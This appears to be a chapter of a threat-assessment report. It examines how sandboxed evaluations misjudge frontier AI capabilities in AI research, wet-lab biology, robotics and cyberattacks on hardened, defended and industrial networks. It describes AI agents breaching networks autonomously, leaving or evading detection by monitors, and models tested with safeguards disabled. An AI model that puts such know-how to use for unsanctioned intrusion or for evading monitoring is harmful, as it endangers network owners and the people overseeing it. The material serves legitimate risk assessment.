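Even on ordinary computers, a container's resource limits affect the result. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a suite of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. In the strictest, each container had exactly the recommended memory and processing power, and the system killed it as soon as it exceeded them. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher in the loosest setting, which had no cap, than in the strictest.

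Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Raising the cap to three times the recommended level cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but success did not measurably improve, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised success by almost 4. Fewer errors can therefore explain less than half of that gain, and Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with plenty of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models began by installing a large set of standard packages, and under a tight cap the container ran out of memory before they started writing the solution.

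The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Tight memory caps therefore make an agent look somewhat weaker than it would be if an attacker ran it on a large machine. These figures come from tasks already adapted to fit in a container, so we can infer little from them about work that needs far more memory from the start.

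Anthropic also reports that time limits sometimes matter, but gives no figure. Luo and colleagues provide one from AutoDataBench, which tests how well agents write training tasks. The agent Kimi K3 scored 0.184 out of 1 with 45 minutes per task and 0.541 with 180 minutes, although the two sets of runs also differed in some other respects. A good training task is solved sometimes but not always by another model, and the agent can learn how hard its draft is only by running that model on it, so more time allowed more trials. The same should hold for most experimental research, where a short limit can make a capable agent look poor.

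### AI research on a few GPUs and on a cluster

Hardware limits matter most for tests of AI research. Many threat assessments ask whether a model could do much of the work of building its successors, because that could speed up progress in every other dangerous capability and leave less time to prepare safeguards. The tests typically give an agent one GPU or a few, whereas companies train frontier models on clusters of many thousands of chips. Some of the necessary skills are visible on a small machine, and others appear only at scale:

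| Skill | What a few GPUs can show | What only a large cluster can show |
|---|---|---|
| Writing training code | Whether the code trains a small model | Whether it works across thousands of chips |
| Making code faster | How well it uses one chip | How long chips wait for data from one another |
| Choosing experiments | Whether the agent picks useful small experiments and reads them correctly | Whether an improvement in small models survives in large ones |
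| Preparing data | Whether the data helps a small model | Whether it helps a model that has already learned from far more |
| Keeping a run going | Whether the agent recovers from a fault that the test author planned | Whether it can diagnose unplanned faults and unstable training over weeks |
| Spending the budget | How it divides a few GPU-hours | Whether it can judge when to commit much of a company's computing power to one run |

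Tests on a single GPU rarely include the hardware failures that operators of large clusters deal with all day. Suppose a chip fails on average once every five years, or 43,800 hours. An eight-hour test on one GPU then has about a 1 in 5,500 chance of encountering a failure, while a cluster of 20,000 such chips has one about every two hours. An agent could therefore pass every single-GPU test without ever having handled a hardware failure.

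It is harder to test whether an agent can judge which small-scale results will hold up in larger models. If an agent finds ten changes that improve a small model, but only three of them improve a large one, a test on the small model would count all ten as successes. Researchers can partly check for this by training models of several sizes and seeing whether the improvements shrink as the models grow, but they would still miss problems that begin only at frontier scale.

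Evaluation suites contain few tasks that need licensed software or special hardware. SWE-Serve has only four, all on distributed execution, and Luo and colleagues' test involves no training run. They score each training task that an agent produces on whether it works, is new, has the right difficulty and exercises the intended behaviour, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether such tasks would repair the target model's weaknesses. A high score would therefore show that an agent can produce data to a specification, but not that training on the data improves the model.

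Small tests probably overstate how much of frontier research an agent could do alone. Few people outside the largest companies have worked on the clusters used for this research, so there is little public material to learn from, and feedback is slow and expensive. But small tests may also understate what an agent could do, because inside a company it would have tools that already restart failed jobs and divide work among chips, as well as far more time and computing power than most tests allow. The jump in Kimi K3's score shows how much a longer limit alone may change results.

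Which error matters more depends on the threat model. If the threat is a company that uses agents to speed up its own research, human engineers can keep the cluster running while agents write code and run thousands of small experiments. The audit can therefore give cluster tasks a low weight, and small tests cover much of what matters. If the threat is a model that trains its successor without human help, every row of the table is necessary, and good results on one GPU leave most of the question unanswered. If the threat is a group with only a few GPUs, the small test machine is close to what the group would use.

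Nobody seems to have published a test that gives the same agent the same research problem on a few GPUs and on a frontier cluster, so the size of the gap is unknown. Few evaluators could afford such a test. For now, evidence about research at full scale has to come from inside the companies that own the clusters, as in METR's study of research speed at Anthropic.

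## Laboratory work and other physical tasks

An evaluator without a frontier cluster can still run the same training code on one GPU, but laboratory work has no such reduced version because an agent in a container can't handle physical materials. Test authors usually replace bench tasks with questions about them, so auditors should record nearly all written laboratory tests as "simplified". The difference between doing bench work and answering questions about it matters most for biological and chemical threat models, in which somebody eventually has to make a substance.

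### What a written test leaves out

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The best model at the time scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions from their own specialties, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026). But each question already contains the observations its author thought relevant. Someone working in a laboratory has to notice them among many irrelevant ones and then carry out the fix by hand.

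Hand technique is the most obvious skill that sandboxed evaluations omit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners worked in a real laboratory. Before the main tasks, participants had to measure out small volumes of dyed liquid accurately. They could all look up how to use a pipette, but so few succeeded at first that the researchers added a lower standard on the second day so that people could move on.

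Judging a sample by eye is also hard to test with a written question, because whoever describes the cells has already made most of the judgment about whether they are healthy. Participants in the trial, with or without AI, named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn such skills better from a demonstration than from text.

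A written test can cover sterile technique, but a mistake on the test doesn't contaminate anything. In the lab, contamination may stay invisible for days, and by then nobody can tell which movement caused it.

Other faults appear only when someone does the work. In *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent used a robot arm to pour water into dishes. The agent weighed the dish and found that water kept arriving after it had stopped the pour. It made a rule to stop 0.8 grams early, and two runs later changed this to 1.2 grams. It could hardly have worked out either number from a description of the cup.

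Some newer tests close part of the gap. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November, with 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that older tests rely on images selected for scientific papers and so may miss the ambiguity of daily work. According to *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), from the Chinese outlet DeepTech深科技, the new tasks come from real experiments at Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, and include photographs of gels and colony plates, microscope images and instrument readings. Such images test judgment by eye better than written descriptions do, though somebody else still prepares, focuses and takes them for the agent.

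Realism also tends to lower scores. Models did worse on *LABBench2* (2026) than on its predecessor, LAB-Bench, with differences in accuracy of 26% to 46%. The paper attributes the drop to more realistic tasks, which require models to find information in files and write their own answers. Some of the drop must come from removing answer options that a model could guess from, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of realism alone.

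*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a separate test with nearly the same name, examines a skill that most written questions do not reveal. In each of its 20 tasks, agents received a laboratory's records up to a certain decision and had to choose the next step. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted the earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed, so their main weakness was failing to notice what mattered. These scores may be somewhat harsh, because the criteria follow the laboratory's own decision, which may not have been the only sensible choice, and because Reilly and colleagues reworked tasks that an agent had passed too easily.

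### Two studies of beginners

Two studies from February 2026 measured how much AI helps beginners with biology, and at first sight they disagree.

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 for Active Site, a research nonprofit. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their usual safety classifiers. The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Its five tasks together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists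 who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The main result shows no sign of a benefit from AI (P = 0.759), but it doesn't rule one out. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and the trial lost most of its statistical power because success was much rarer than experts had forecast. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

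There were more signs that AI helped with individual tasks. In Active Site's summary, the AI group did better at pipetting (82% against 78%), cell culture (69% against 55%), virus production (18% against 12%) and measuring RNA (10% against 7%), and slightly worse at molecular cloning (16% against 18%). The strongest result was for cell culture, with a P value of 0.059 for all participants and 0.025 for those who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier.

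Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them (Active Site's summary says 16 of 17). This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the same people did successive steps, so a few strong participants could put their group ahead on many of them. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). Modest help seems more likely than none, but the trial can't establish it.

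In both groups of the trial, multiplying the success rates of separate steps, a common shortcut in threat assessments, would also have underestimated the chance of completing all three core tasks. Multiplication gives 0.69 × 0.16 × 0.18, or about 2%, with AI and about 1% without it, while the actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. People who managed one task were evidently more likely to manage the others, and participants had to complete cell culture before they could start virus production. Only nine participants across both groups completed all three tasks, so the size of the discrepancy is uncertain.

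Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, kept everything on the computer. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, from multiple-choice questions to programming, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI also beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four sets for which there were expert scores. On many sets the models did better alone than with a novice, so people were failing to draw out some of what the models could do. (The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose about 3.4 times.)

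| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Five hands-on laboratory tasks | Eight sets of questions and computing tasks |
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates | 57, of whom 47 had technical backgrounds |
| Time available | 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Main measure | Completing all three core tasks | Accuracy of answers |
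| Internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Internet and AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |

The laboratory trial and the computer study differ in much more than whether the work was physical, so the gap between their results does not isolate the effect of physical work. Dividing the trial's 1.42 by the computer study's 3.4 gives about 0.4, but this does not justify discounting every digital result by that factor.

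The two ratios had different upper limits. In the laboratory, 55% of people without AI succeeded at cell culture, so even perfect help could have raised that rate by a factor of only 1.8. In the computer study, accuracy started at about 5%, so it could have risen twentyfold.

The participants without AI also had far more time in the laboratory trial than in the computer study, which may have let them find more information for themselves. One set of tasks in the computer study suggests how much this can matter. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper for a long virology problem, and the advantage of AI disappeared (average scores were 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without). They think providing the paper removed the search that AI would have helped with, though they also report that a missing part of the instructions and some refusals by the models affected this set.

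The studies' participants also had different backgrounds. Half of the laboratory participants studied a biology-related subject. In the computer study, 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did the coding tasks, and ten people from fields such as philosophy and English did the written tasks. Some people in both computer-study groups already had experience prompting or evaluating AI models.

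Chan and colleagues likewise warn against comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of study. Nobody seems to have published a matched comparison, in which some beginners from a single pool would plan a workflow on a computer while others carried out the same workflow.

### Bad advice and unskilled hands

The nearest substitute is a new analysis of the laboratory trial. In November, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find where the molecular cloning task had failed. In that task, people first choose materials and a method, which is a purely digital step, and then work at the bench.

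The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. Only 12 produced a correct result, so it looked as if clumsy hands had stopped most of them. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, of which the right ones were only a part. The notebooks show how many people got through each stage:

| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
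| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Up to 12 out of 29 (41%) therefore succeeded at the hands-on stage, whereas the original count implies 12 out of 56 (21%). Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice on the digital step, and that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

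By a rough calculation, if all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, a success rate of 32% instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because people who chose correctly in 2025 may also have been more careful at the bench. It also covers only one of the three core tasks, and virus production had a success rate of just 18%.

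Evaluators need different evidence for the two kinds of failure. They can run the digital step in a container and retest it whenever a new model comes out. They can't update the 41% figure that way, because it depends on people's manual skill and on how well a model can coach them through a problem.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable hands-on trial of novices with 2026 models. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial mostly used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and four new frontier models came out during the study, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the people who ran it. The post also reports that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph may be the easiest way to show a model what has gone wrong. Uploading more pictures did not predict success at cell culture, so it is unclear how much this held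 them back. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. An assessor in late 2026 should treat 5.2% as a result for mid-2025 models and shouldn't use it to rule out uplift from current ones.

The UK AI Security Institute reported stronger effects in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of its own tests. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than those with only the internet. It also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first finding is about writing a plan, where the computer study also found large effects. Success in the laboratory is more directly relevant to a threat, but some of Active Site's participants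 also succeeded at hard tasks without AI, so the novices' success doesn't by itself show uplift.

### AI that designs experiments for trained staff

An attacker may not need novices. Trained people can carry out experiments that an AI model designs, and the model's inability to do physical work then matters much less.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a test, run with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, in which GPT-5 had to improve a standard laboratory protocol for copying DNA. The model proposed a batch of changes, scientists tried them and uploaded the results, and the model used the best results to propose the next batch. The researchers kept the prompts fixed and gave no suggestions of their own. The final protocol produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of starting material, and repeated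 experiments confirmed the gain.

This is good evidence that a model can improve real experiments when competent people do the bench work, but weaker evidence of how often it would succeed in other settings. OpenAI notes that the improvements are specific to its set-up, and many of the promising changes had smaller effects when the scientists tested them again.

OpenAI also chose the protocol partly because each experiment took only a day or two and produced a clear number to improve. Evaluators choose tasks for containers on similar grounds, so a form of sandboxability bias can persist in a real laboratory. A project whose experiments take months, or fail for unclear reasons, would be a harder test. More broadly, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory than in other research, according to Hall, in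 *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

As in the fraud example, the weight of the untested physical tasks depends on the attacker. Most hands-on tasks would get a weight of 5 for a beginner working alone, and zero for a group whose skilled staff can do the bench work without AI. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for different groups of users. They expect well-resourced groups to gain less in relative terms, but point out that even a modest improvement could matter more for people who have specialists and equipment.

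### Robots at the bench

Robots could in principle also replace the trained staff. OpenAI's project included a robot, built with the company Robot on Rails, that turned a protocol written in plain English into movements. An improved protocol from the first round of experiments did 2.39 times as well as the standard one when people carried it out and 2.13 times as well when the robot did. But the robot's absolute yield was about ten times lower than the human scientists'. The robot was thus good enough for comparing the two protocols, but much worse than a person at making the product, which is what an attacker would care about.

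Chan and colleagues describe other systems of this kind. In one, a program written by o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, successfully directed a liquid-handling robot in three validation experiments. In BioMARS, AI agents ran a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people do. Such results depend heavily on computer-controlled equipment, which somebody has to buy, set up and keep supplied.

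Xu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 at a more ordinary laboratory bench, with a single robot arm, three cameras and unmodified instruments. The hot plate had no computer connection, so the agent turned its knob with the gripper and read the display through a camera. The agent wrote its own programs for pouring, heating, dividing liquid between dishes and measuring electrical resistance, and saved what it learned for the next run. Its third pouring run took under 9 minutes, down from 21 on the first.

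The last task was a four-hour procedure for making a conductive gel. The agent combined the programs it had written for the earlier tasks and produced two gels. One conducted electricity as well as a gel made by hand from the same recipe, and the other conducted somewhat better. At one point the agent believed it was holding a lid, saw in the camera images that the lid was lying on the bench, and picked it up again. A written test would probably never have shown whether the agent could recover from such a mistake.

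The project still leaves out much of the work in a biological threat model. A human operator refilled supplies, exchanged vessels and changed cables whenever the agent asked. Most versions of a task ran only once or twice. None of the five tasks involved living cells, so contamination could not ruin a result days later.

Xu and colleagues also report that the kinds of operation in their tasks make up 55% to 63% of the operations in three collections of laboratory protocols. An assessor shouldn't treat that figure as the share of laboratory work the tasks cover, because pouring 20 grams of water to within 1 gram and measuring out a 1-milligram droplet count as the same kind of operation.

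Getting a robot to work in a new place can also be slow. Xu and colleagues cite a system called WetRobo that took 2 hours and 40 minutes to open an incubator door the first time, and three and a half minutes on a later attempt. A short test could therefore make a robot look far less capable than it would be after a week in the same laboratory.

### Humanoid robots

Outside the laboratory, threat models may include carrying, assembling or tampering with objects. Evaluators can test such tasks without a real robot by having a language model control a simulated humanoid. If a model succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts spread over ten tasks, the margin of error from chance alone is about 10 percentage points either way. With only ten tasks, the success rate on a different set could easily fall outside that margin.

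A simulated body has only the problems that somebody programmed into it. Simulators usually handle rigid objects much better than liquids, cloth or cables. A real robot also has motors that heat up and wear out, cameras that get dirty, and grippers that slip on wet surfaces, and it may break when it falls. So a model would probably do worse with a real body than with a simulated one. But a company building a robot would probably use models trained for movement, so a test of a general-purpose language model may understate what current robots can do.

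A trial in a real workplace would avoid the problems of simulation, but it might cover only a narrow range of work. Suppose a humanoid robot picks and packs parts on a factory production line with 96% success. It handles similar parts in similar places all day, so the trial would be direct evidence about repetitive handling but much weaker evidence about work in an unfamiliar building.

Even 96% may be too low for a long procedure. If a robot got each step right 96% of the time and its errors were independent, it would have only a 44% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. At 99% per step, the figure Xu and colleagues use to illustrate the problem, the chance would be 82%. A factory robot that drops a part can often pick up another one, so a single mistake matters little. In a laboratory, a mistake at step 3 may spoil the sample without visible sign, and the robot would then waste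 the remaining 17 steps.

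## Attacks on defended networks and industrial control systems

Breaking into a computer network requires no laboratory or robot, so evaluators can reproduce much more of a cyberattack than of a biological attack in a closed test environment. But they often leave out the security staff who would notice an intruder and respond, and they usually test attacks on factories or power stations without using a real plant.

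### From single skills to whole networks

Cyber tests come in two main forms. In a single-skill challenge, the agent looks for a weakness in one target and retrieves hidden data. A cyber range is a simulated network, where the agent has to get into one machine, use what it finds there to reach the next, and recover when something fails.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs both kinds. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level single-skill challenges. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all attempts. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person about 20 hours.

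Nobody could have predicted the completion rate of 3 runs in 10 from the 73% success rate on expert challenges. If the 32 steps were independent, an agent would need to succeed at each about 96% of the time to finish three runs in ten. Most steps must be easier than an expert challenge, and an agent can often retry a step. But it also has to maintain a plan across many machines, which a single-skill challenge doesn't require.

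Counting steps can also make an agent look closer to finishing an attack than it is. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers models released up to February 2026, the best run on the company network completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%). Those steps accounted for only about 6 of the 14 hours (43%) that the researchers estimated at the time an expert would need, because the later steps take longer.

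The Last Ones is also an easy target. It has about 20 machines, the designers planted a vulnerable route for the agent to find, and the agent starts with access to the network. AISI notes that its ranges at that time had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents were not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. A real intruder who sets off alerts at step 5 may never reach step 6. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

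AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) give later results. In order, they are:

| Range | Model | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
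| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The jump to Zero Energy, which AISI published on December 1, is much too large to be explained by chance.

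### A failed industrial test that did not test industrial skills

Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the computers and devices that run a plant. The newest models in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress* averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps. Mythos Preview also failed to finish in April, but AISI reports that it got stuck on the simulation's ordinary IT sections and cautions that the failure doesn't necessarily show it is weak at attacking industrial systems.

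The chance of finishing such a range is a product:

chance of finishing = (chance of getting through the IT part) × (chance of finishing the industrial part from there)

If an agent never gets through the IT part, the score is zero whether its chance of completing the industrial part is 0% or 100%. An assessor should therefore record the IT steps as failed and the industrial steps as untested. The distinction matters if the attacker in the threat model already has access to the plant's control network, or has people who can get it.

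The later version's success rate on the industrial part is also uncertain. It finished 3 of 10 runs, so the rate could be anywhere from 30%, if all ten runs reached that part, to 100%, if only three did. Evaluators could settle this by reporting how many runs reached the industrial part, or by starting some runs there.

A stall can have other causes too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that progress through a range doesn't reveal whether a model lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long task. The agent may also have reached its limit on tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress* found gains of up to 59% when researchers raised that limit from 10 million to 100 million.

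An assessor who ruled out industrial attacks based on the April result would soon have had to withdraw that conclusion, even though the model's name had not changed. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what the best models can do.

### What a simulated plant leaves out

Even a finished run on an industrial range is some distance from physical damage. A real plant runs on controllers, which are small, rugged computers that read sensors and operate valves, pumps and motors. One site may have controllers from several makers, some of them decades old, with quirks that only its own engineers know. A software imitation leaves those quirks out, as simulated sensors and robots do. (The makers' own programming tools often need a licence, so evaluators may have to replace those as well.)

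The physical process is usually missing from these evaluations too. A simulated tank heats up according to an equation that somebody chose, while a real tank may take hours to heat up and may lose heat in cold weather. An agent that changes a setting in the simulation has shown that it can send a command, but not that the command would make a real tank overheat.

Many plants also have a separate safety system that shuts equipment down when a reading passes a limit, whatever the ordinary controllers are doing. Some protections, such as pressure relief valves, need no computer. In threat models that involve explosions or long power cuts, these protections usually have to fail, so a range without them can test only part of the attack.

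Finally, a real plant has operators, whose behavior a script cannot reproduce convincingly. They may notice that a reading makes no sense, phone a colleague standing next to the machine, and take over by hand. They may also misread an alarm during a night shift and make things worse.

Most of these omissions make an attack look easier than it would be. But real plants can also be easier targets than a tidy simulation, because they may have neglected equipment or forgotten remote connections for contractors. According to *Cyber chief*, a November announcement from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that finds long-standing weaknesses. The agency expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, but its forecast doesn't establish how many would cause physical damage.

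For an industrial threat model, it helps to have the audit separate three outcomes: reaching the control system, changing how the equipment runs, and causing damage despite the safety systems and the staff. Simulated plants provide reasonable evidence about reaching the control system, less about changing how the equipment runs, and very little about causing damage.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

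People often use "well-defended" to mean either hardened or actively defended. A hardened network has few weaknesses because its owners have configured it carefully, restricted access and installed protective software. An actively defended network also has people or automated systems that look for intruders and remove them. Zero Energy is hardened but has almost no active defence.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes in detail a range that AISI built with the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped to review its security architecture. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research, with three separate Windows environments, encrypted or signed internal traffic and protective software on the machines. Nobody planted a route for the agent to find. The agent received no login details, and its one goal was to gain administrative control of the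 research systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that its chief executive had expected the range to hold much longer. Both models ran experiments on the network and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

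Twelve successes in twelve runs make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely, but only on this network. Running the same range again provides no evidence about other networks, and Zero Energy is unusual in several ways. Zorz lists the main ones:

- The range had no security team and no human or AI response to incidents.
- AISI switched off one group of Windows protections because it worked badly in nested virtualization, where one virtual machine runs inside another.
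- The software had no security updates from September 2026 or later.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems.
- A configuration mistake let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The missing Windows protections are a clear case of sandboxability bias within a single task. A real company could have used these protections, but they did not suit the test environment, so the agents never faced them.

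Some of the differences may have made the attack harder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a smaller network gives an intruder fewer ways in, and that the agents had no internet access. AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because bigger budgets, better software around the model or human help could improve on it. In the next version, AISI plans to test attackers who start outside the network separately from those who already have a foothold, which would remove the confusion that the configuration mistake caused.

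AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. They are more relevant to the threat from attackers who wait for a comparable model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. AISI estimated that the best downloadable models in mid-2026 trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

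OpenAI defines "Critical", its top risk level for cyber capability, by what a model can do to hardened targets. A model can qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on such a target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI judges that its results support the "Critical" rating for the two Astra models. This seems fair, because that criterion doesn't require the target to have a security team. However, the rating doesn't prove that the models can stay hidden in a monitored network.

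Tests by the security company Irregular support this caution. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, again with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any at the highest difficulty. The evaluators still simplified some targets. For example, GPT-6 Astra broke into part of a common web browser, but the evaluators had switched off a protective layer that a complete attack would also have to defeat.

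On separate, narrower challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% at attacking simulated networks, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 94%, but only 52% at evading detection, compared with Sol's 51%. An attacker would need to evade detection on an actively defended network. Sol also failed every run of Zero Energy despite its 94% average on the narrow network challenges, so high scores on small tasks are a poor guide to performance on whole attacks.

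Irregular concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets", but AISI found that the same model could take over a hardened network every time. The two probably mean different things by "hardened". An assessor needs to know which protections each target had, and whether anyone was monitoring it, before relying on either conclusion.

### Ranges with defenders

A few ranges include some active defence. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, 113 of them decoys. Some networks have antivirus software or honeypots, which are false targets that reveal an intruder. An AI defender also watches some networks for suspicious activity, such as repeated failed logins, and reacts to it.

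The best of six systems, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, completed 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks, and 46.3% when the researchers gave it concrete hints. Agents could adapt to simple defences. For example, when antivirus software removed one of their files, they could alter it and quickly regain access. But they also set off honeypots repeatedly and left warnings in the logs, which might have exposed them to a real security team.

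The 31.7% combines results from defended ranges and ranges with few or no defences, so it doesn't show how much the defences helped. Liu and colleagues also stopped each task after two hours, so even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, would have failed.

AgentCyberRange leaves out phishing and other social engineering, attacks through suppliers, abuse of cloud accounts, and attacks on Windows domains, which many companies use to manage staff accounts and computers. Its networks consist of Docker containers, which usually run Linux, and this may explain why the Windows attacks are missing. Many of the excluded attacks are common ways into a real company, so a low score would be weak evidence that an agent could not break into one.

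*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) measures the effect of defenders more directly. On ranges without defenders, AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time, depending on the test. With AI defenders, they succeeded 0% to 55% of the time. In a military scenario, the defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a company scenario, it cut the number of captured machines by 45% and tripled the time the attacker needed.

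These results suggest that scores from undefended ranges can greatly overstate success against an active defender. An assessor can't use them to calculate a discount for Zero Energy, because the attacker models were older (the strongest was Claude Opus 4.6) and the networks were different. The defenders also used general instructions that weren't tuned for each network, so they might have done better with more preparation.

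A simulated defender may also have an easier job than a real one. Real employees forget passwords, install odd programs and log in from hotels, and a security team has to find the intruder among the false alarms. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated defence, notes that people still have to judge which alerts are real and choose the best response. If a range has no simulated employees, almost any unusual activity in it comes from the attacker. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), which also sets AI attackers against an AI defender, the defender starts work 30 minutes before the attack. The paper records how long the defender takes to notice the attacker and what gave the attacker away. Other range tests would be more useful if they reported the same.

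### Tests on real and copied networks

Testing on a working network provides the real configuration, real users and, if the owners allow it, the real security team. However, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that a live test gives up the controlled conditions that protect other people's systems and let evaluators compare agents.

AISI avoided some of these problems by attacking a copy of its own research platform. The copy ran in the cloud and had the same detection systems and defences as the original, but no real data. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise, in which the attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a way to reach other users' data by chaining five steps, at a cost of under £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would have been unlikely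 to find it.

The institute also checked which defences detected the autonomous agent. A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system correctly identified some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour as abnormal.

This is better evidence about defended targets than AISI's ranges can provide, because nobody designed the platform to be broken into. But the exercise started with insider access and covered only one organisation, whose engineers were expecting an attack. It also measured whether the monitoring raised an alert, not whether a person would have read it and stopped the agent in time.

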